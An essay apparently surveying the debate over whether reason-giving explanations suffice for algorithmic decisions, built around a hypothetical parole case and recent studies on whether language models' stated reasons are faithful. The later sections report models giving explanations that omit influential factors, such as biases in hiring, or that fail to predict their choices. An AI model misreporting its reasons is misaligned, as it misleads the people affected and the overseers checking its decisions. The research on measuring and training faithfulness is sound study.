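Many people talk about a machine's goals and beliefs whether or not they think it has a mind. It is a separate question whether they should accept such talk as an explanation when a machine decides something important about them. Suppose that Marcus, a 22-year-old prisoner with three previous convictions, applies for parole and does not get it. In one version of the story, an official turns him down. In the other, an algorithm rates him as high-risk and the parole board follows the rating. Marcus asks why, and he might hear any of these invented answers:

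| Who decided | Explanation by reasons | Explanation by design |
|---|---|---|
| An official | "I wanted to protect the public, and I thought Marcus would probably reoffend because he is young and has three convictions." | "Reading the file activated some neurons that favored release and others that favored refusal. Those favoring refusal suppressed the rest." |
| An algorithm | "The system aims to predict who will reoffend. It takes Marcus to be high-risk because he is young and has three convictions." | "The program turned the file into 80 numbers and passed them through layers of 10, 40 and 4 units, which weighted and combined them. The result was 0.81, and anything above 0.5 counts as high-risk." |

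Nobody could describe in detail what the official's neurons did in a real decision. Engineers could supply every number in the algorithm's calculation, but Marcus would learn very little from them.

### The argument for accepting reasons

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that reasons should normally satisfy Marcus in both versions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

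1. Human decisions are opaque. Officials can give reasons, but they cannot observe the processes that led to their decisions, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones.
2. People accept reasons from officials anyway.
3. Engineers can provide similar explanations of what an algorithm decides.
4. The standard of explanation should depend on what is at stake and not on whether a person or a machine decides, unless something justifies a difference.
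5. So explanations by reasons should normally be enough for algorithms too, and are preferable to accounts of their inner workings.

In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should make decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could explain them fully and satisfactorily. Zerilli and colleagues, responding to proposals like this one, support a legal right to an explanation but see a double standard in asking more of machines than anyone asks of judges.

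Their evidence about judges is fairly strong. Prejudicial news coverage seems to affect judges about as much as jurors, although both try to be impartial. A judge who has already decided what outcome is fair may search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely reconsider a judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. People may overlook these problems because they overrate their understanding of a human decision until they have to explain it, as in the experiments with judges and algorithms. But this evidence shows only that official reasons are sometimes wrong or incomplete, not that they are wrong as often as the reasons people give for an algorithm's decisions.

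The claim that algorithms can be explained in a similar way relies on four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues described in 2018. The board could tell Marcus how much each fact counted for or against him, or what share of prisoners his age get a low rating. It could also describe a similar prisoner who reoffended, or tell Marcus that he would have received a low rating with one fewer conviction. None of these explanations mentions a belief or a desire, and a forecaster could explain a prediction of rain in all four ways. But like an official's reasons, they are short and cite facts Marcus can understand and dispute.

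Zerilli and colleagues also consider possible grounds for treating machines differently from people. One is that a single algorithm may affect millions of people, but they point out that a supreme court ruling may do the same. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm for a bad decision. They answer that punishment is needed only because people have motives that lead them astray. They accept, however, that regulators could probably demand more of algorithms that had become much fairer and more accurate than people.

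### When reasons are not enough

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation by reasons is good enough only if it is brief enough to understand and helps people predict what the system will do in other cases. If the algorithm rated Marcus as high-risk because he is young and has three convictions, it should usually rate similar prisoners the same way and a 50-year-old first offender lower. People need only be able to predict an algorithm from these explanations as well as they can predict officials from the reasons officials give, although Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how well they can predict officials.

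An explanation can pass this test without describing everything inside the system. For example, researchers found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Saying that it "believed" snow indicates a wolf is enough to show that its reason was bad. Similarly, Marcus would have grounds to challenge the decision if he learned that the algorithm counted his ethnicity against him, even if he knew nothing about its layers.

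Zerilli accepts that an explanation without mental terms would do just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means that usefulness matters, not beliefs and desires as such.

He thinks a design explanation is necessary when the stated reasons do not predict what the system does, and when engineers want to repair or improve it. People should also expect a fuller account when the system is very simple. For example, if the parole algorithm only adds up points, the board can show Marcus the points.

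Sometimes the reason for an automated decision is clear but puzzling. One medical system found that patients with asthma were more likely than others to recover from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. It would therefore have been dangerous to conclude that they needed less care. To judge a decision based on such a correlation, people need to know where it came from, and in some cases nobody may know.

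### Design faults and unreadable networks

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms. One of their arguments concerns the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false signal about the airplane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. In the language of reasons, the system "believed" the airplane was going up and acted on that belief. This explanation leaves out the engineers' mistake of letting the system depend so heavily on one sensor.

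We also explain some human behaviour by a malfunction. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we explain this by the disorder and not by a wish to insult anyone. But we can rarely explain human actions this way, whereas engineers can often examine an algorithm's design and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should therefore require algorithms to be more transparent than people unless the drawbacks are too great.

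The crash is a good counterexample to a general preference for reasons, but not to Zerilli's later view, which makes an exception for malfunctions. The right explanation also depends on who is asking. Suppose a clerk has entered another prisoner's convictions in Marcus's file. If Marcus is told "The system believed that you have three convictions", he knows what to dispute. The engineers need to know why the database accepted the error so that they can prevent another one. Their responsibility for the design is a good reason to make them explain it to a regulator, but Marcus may still be better off with the shorter answer.

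Engineers can also check the shorter answer by removing one conviction from Marcus's file and running the program again to see whether the rating changes. Nobody can do this properly with an official, who will remember the original file.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no reasons that anyone can state. They imagine one that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs representing pixel colors. Its answer might depend heavily on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each *x* is the value of one pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity. A simpler model may approximate what the network does, but they doubt that anyone could verify that it had captured the real grounds for the network's answer. They conclude that only a design explanation is possible.

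That conclusion does not help Marcus much, because engineers may understand such a formula no better than he does. If a parole algorithm worked this way, it would be more natural to conclude that the board should not use it. Zerilli could reply that an approximation is acceptable if it predicts the ratings well. But the approximation might work for most prisoners and fail for an unusual one, and Marcus cannot know whether he is unusual.

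### Whether giving a reason commits anyone to it

McGeer and Zawidzki have argued that giving reasons changes the people who give them. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects that Zerilli and colleagues overlook this effect. Suppose the official tells Marcus that his age counted against him, when in fact his ethnicity influenced the decision. The official is now under pressure to act on the reason he gave. Colleagues may object if he releases another prisoner of the same age with a similar record. He will therefore tend to consider age in later decisions, even if it did not matter in this one.

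Many systems for explaining algorithms are separate programs that cannot alter the algorithm. If such a program cites age when the algorithm relies on ethnicity, the mismatch will continue until a programmer notices. Peters worries that people will trust these explanations too much, because they are used to reasons from people who will try to act in line with them.

His evidence includes experiments that others have used to show how little people know about their own reasons. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. But when they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In another study, researchers misled people about which political statements they had agreed with. The participants' opinions shifted toward the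 views they were told they held, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

These studies show that people stick to a choice after defending it, but not that they go on applying the reason they gave, as Peters's argument about the official requires. He adds that people seldom accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons, but this may be because they seldom see enough of another person's decisions to notice. He knew of no study that compared people's reasons with explanations of algorithms as predictors of later decisions.

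The commitment also comes too late for Marcus, because it cannot make age the reason for a refusal that has already happened. It may still make the official fairer or more predictable to the next prisoner. Peters accepts that nobody can change the cause of a past decision. His argument gives us a reason to trust officials over a series of decisions, as long as somebody checks whether they are consistent.

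### Whether human opacity is safer

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that algorithms are at least as transparent as people, but he argues that there is still reason for concern. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from person to person, change slowly, and have results we have long experience of, whereas AI systems differ widely and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is the fear that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do.

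Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too. Hill answers that an algorithm may discriminate in new ways, and that the discrimination may be hidden in new ways. A lawyer reading the official's decision about Marcus will know to look for racial prejudice, but she may not think to check whether an algorithm has marked him down for a harmless detail that is more common in his ethnic group.

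Hill does not think this is a double standard, since he would be equally wary of a new kind of human whose hidden processes were just as varied and unpredictable. Zerilli and colleagues could accept that principle, because they allow different standards when something justifies them. To reject his conclusion, they would have to deny that the extra danger is real or that more transparency would reduce it. Hill may be too generous to people, whose familiar prejudices have done enormous harm. And if the problem is that an algorithm might do something unexpected, testing it on thousands of cases may be more useful than explaining one decision better. But Hill is right in his main point, that an algorithm can be no more opaque than an official and still be less safe to rely on.

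### Whether language models give their real reasons

Most of this debate concerned algorithms that produce a score but no explanation, which has to come from someone or something else. A language model could decide Marcus's case and also write the reasons for the decision. Researchers call such reasons faithful if they reflect what actually led to it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, in much the way Zerilli's account suggests. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

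(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations were also slightly more helpful than those written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about that particular model, beyond plausible remarks about the question.

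All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation between 5 and 15 percent of the time, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, which suggests they may also be less helpful for parole decisions.

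Mayne and colleagues' results show that a model's reasons are informative. But the study did not test how well people's explanations predict people's decisions, so it does not show that a model's reasons meet Zerilli's standard of being as good a guide as an official's. The results also do not show whether the reasons would be as informative if a model had an incentive to hide something. Zerilli could assume that a simple risk algorithm has no ulterior motives, but this assumption is less safe for a language model.

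Explanations can also mislead by omission. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models on assessing job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, looking for facts that changed the models' decisions but did not appear in their written reasoning. It found some in the hiring task. If Marcus received an explanation like this, every reason in it might be true, but the most objectionable one might be missing.

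If the board says that it refused Marcus because his file contains no job offer, he can test that reason by supplying one and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used the same kind of test on models. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film as the answer to a question was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence did not have this effect.

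In one of the experiment's three parts, adding the missing fact to the rejected option changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. In the other two, the difference was not significant. In an earlier trial, about a third of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing information. Rastogi tested only fairly small open models, so larger ones may do better.

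Such tests are also hard to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, or change its answer because of spacing or capital letters. A changed answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the stated reason was false. Rastogi avoided the first problem by using settings that made each model repeat its answer exactly, and Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness explained less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked. Neither result rules out sensitivity to wording.

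Engineers can train models to give more faithful reasons. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether they changed a model's answer. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report to be helpful, but switch to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. The researchers rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, if at all, to a different kind of insertion.

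This weakens Peters's contrast, because a mismatch between an AI's decisions and its explanations need not last. But the engineers, not the model, corrected the mismatch, and they did so during training. Cheah and colleagues did not show that generating an explanation for Marcus that his age counted against him would lead a model to apply the same reason to the next prisoner.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

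Zerilli and colleagues make a good case that it is unreasonable to reject an algorithm just because nobody can fully explain how it reached a decision, since nobody can do that for a judge either. Their critics give good reasons to ask for more information about algorithms, because engineers can change them and they may fail in unfamiliar ways. But these are mostly reasons to let experts inspect and test a system before a parole board uses it. They do not show that Marcus should receive a description of the system's layers instead of a short list of what counted against him.

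The two sides also disagree about what makes an explanation true. Zerilli accepts reasons if they predict what the system will do, while Günther and Kasirzadeh want them to match what happens inside it. Research on language models mostly measures prediction or the effect of changing the input, so even a very good result would not satisfy someone who wants to know about the inner process.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need instead to understand why a decision is correct. Marcus does need this, since even a perfectly faithful account of a bad decision does not justify it. But he also has an interest in knowing why the board actually refused him. If it did so because of his ethnicity, it wronged him, even if his convictions would have justified the same refusal.
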